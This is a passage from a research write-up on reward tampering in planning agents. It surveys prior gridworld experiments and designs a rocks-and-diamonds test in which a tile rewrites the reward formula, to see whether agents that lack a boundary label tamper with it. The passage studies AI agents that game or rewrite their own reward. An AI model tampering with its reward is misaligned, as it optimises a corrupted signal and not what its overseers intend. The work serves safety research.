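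No published experiment appears to have tested for reward tampering in an agent that learns its world model, learns where its reward function ends, and plans with its current reward function. Courtis and colleagues' OPINE-World learns a transition program and a reward program, but they tested its skill at games, not whether it tampers with its reward.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gave planning agents the chance to tamper with their reward or observations. The agents were approximations of AIXI that scored plans by the reward they would receive. They acted in gridworlds with a special tile, which in different versions replaced the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the process that produces observations. The agents knew the layout from the start, except for the location of the ordinary reward. They used the tile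 if they planned far enough ahead.

The closest method, by Opryshko and colleagues, rejects experiences that would make the agent worse by its current standards. It uses a learned reward model, but an ordinary learning algorithm chooses the actions without planning. The main experiments compare the two possible future policies using the environment's true dynamics, although the method also permits a learned model. For Tomato Watering, the researchers supplied a model without the bucket's illusion, so they had already separated the real tomatoes from the false ones.

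Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimates of the intended return are within ε of the truth for both policies, it rejects any experience that would lower that return by more than 2ε. But this bound must also hold for the policy that tampers, and the agent has no safe data about the states that policy reaches.

| Experiment | What plays the part of the reward function | Does the agent model it? | Does it plan with its current version? |
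|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | a reward or approval function that sends its output through blocks | no | no |
| Çağatan and Zhao | the scoring rule of each gridworld | not separately, though a language model may guess at it | no |
| Africa and Ting | the rule "return the model's grade" | not separately | no |
| Metoyer | the formula for relieving needs | no, but it observes the needs | no |
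| Majha and colleagues | the rule that assigns reward on the grid | yes, as part of its model of the environment | no, it plans for the reward it will receive |
| Opryshko and colleagues | the program that produces the observed reward | yes, with a learned reward model | no, but it uses the current version to judge updates |

### The smallest experiment that would fill the gap

The rocks-and-diamonds board is large enough for a first test. The rock tile's value starts at −1 and changes to K when the agent steps on it. Researchers would train one network to predict the next board and another to predict the reward, without labeling the tile's cell for either network.

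The training records must show the agent that stepping on the tile changes the tile's number, but the rewards must not reveal what the number does. Researchers could arrange this by letting the tile change only in episodes with no rock in the goal area. In those episodes, the reward equals the number of diamonds, whatever the tile shows. In all other episodes, the tile stays at −1 and each rock in the goal area subtracts one point. "Diamonds minus rocks" and "diamonds plus the tile's number times rocks" then both fit every record, so which one the network learns depends on how it generalises.

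After training, the researchers would freeze both networks and let the agent plan once for ten steps. With four possible moves per step, there are about a million plans, so a computer can score them all. Scoring every plan matters because Metoyer's agents failed at a task that an ideal planner would have completed. Planning only once also removes the difference between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents.

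The experiment varies K, for instance 1, 9, 99 and 999, with 20 pairs of networks trained from different random starting points for each value. Testing only K = 1 would not be enough, because the share of the rock's weight that a model can safely take from the tile shrinks as K grows.

The experiment would measure the share of agents that tamper only when they lack a label for the tile. An agent tampers if it changes the tile and then pushes in a rock. Each agent would plan twice with the same networks. The second time, it would reset the tile to its present number in every imagined board before scoring that board, as an agent with a hand-drawn boundary would. As a check, a planner with the true dynamics and the true reward signal should tamper for every K, and the labelled agents should bring in the diamond.

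It would count against the safety claim if agents that predict ordinary boards accurately left the tile alone with the label but tampered without it. That would mean the designer's label provided the safety and planning with the current reward predictor was not enough. Because the search is deterministic, even one such agent would be a real counterexample, and the 20 pairs would show how often training produces one. The evidence would be especially strong if the share of such agents rose with K, since K does not affect the score of an agent with the correct boundary.

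An experiment by Opryshko and colleagues gives a little evidence about what to expect. Their agent with a frozen reward model stayed away from the switch that raised the reward for rocks. But the reward model had learned only from safe boards without the switch, before the agent trained on boards that had it, and the agent did not plan. If no agent tampered for any K in the new experiment, the researchers could unfreeze the networks and add one accident, in which the tile changes while a rock is in the goal area. The reward record would then favour the formula that reads the tile, and the agent would have to work out for itself that the tile is part of its reward function.
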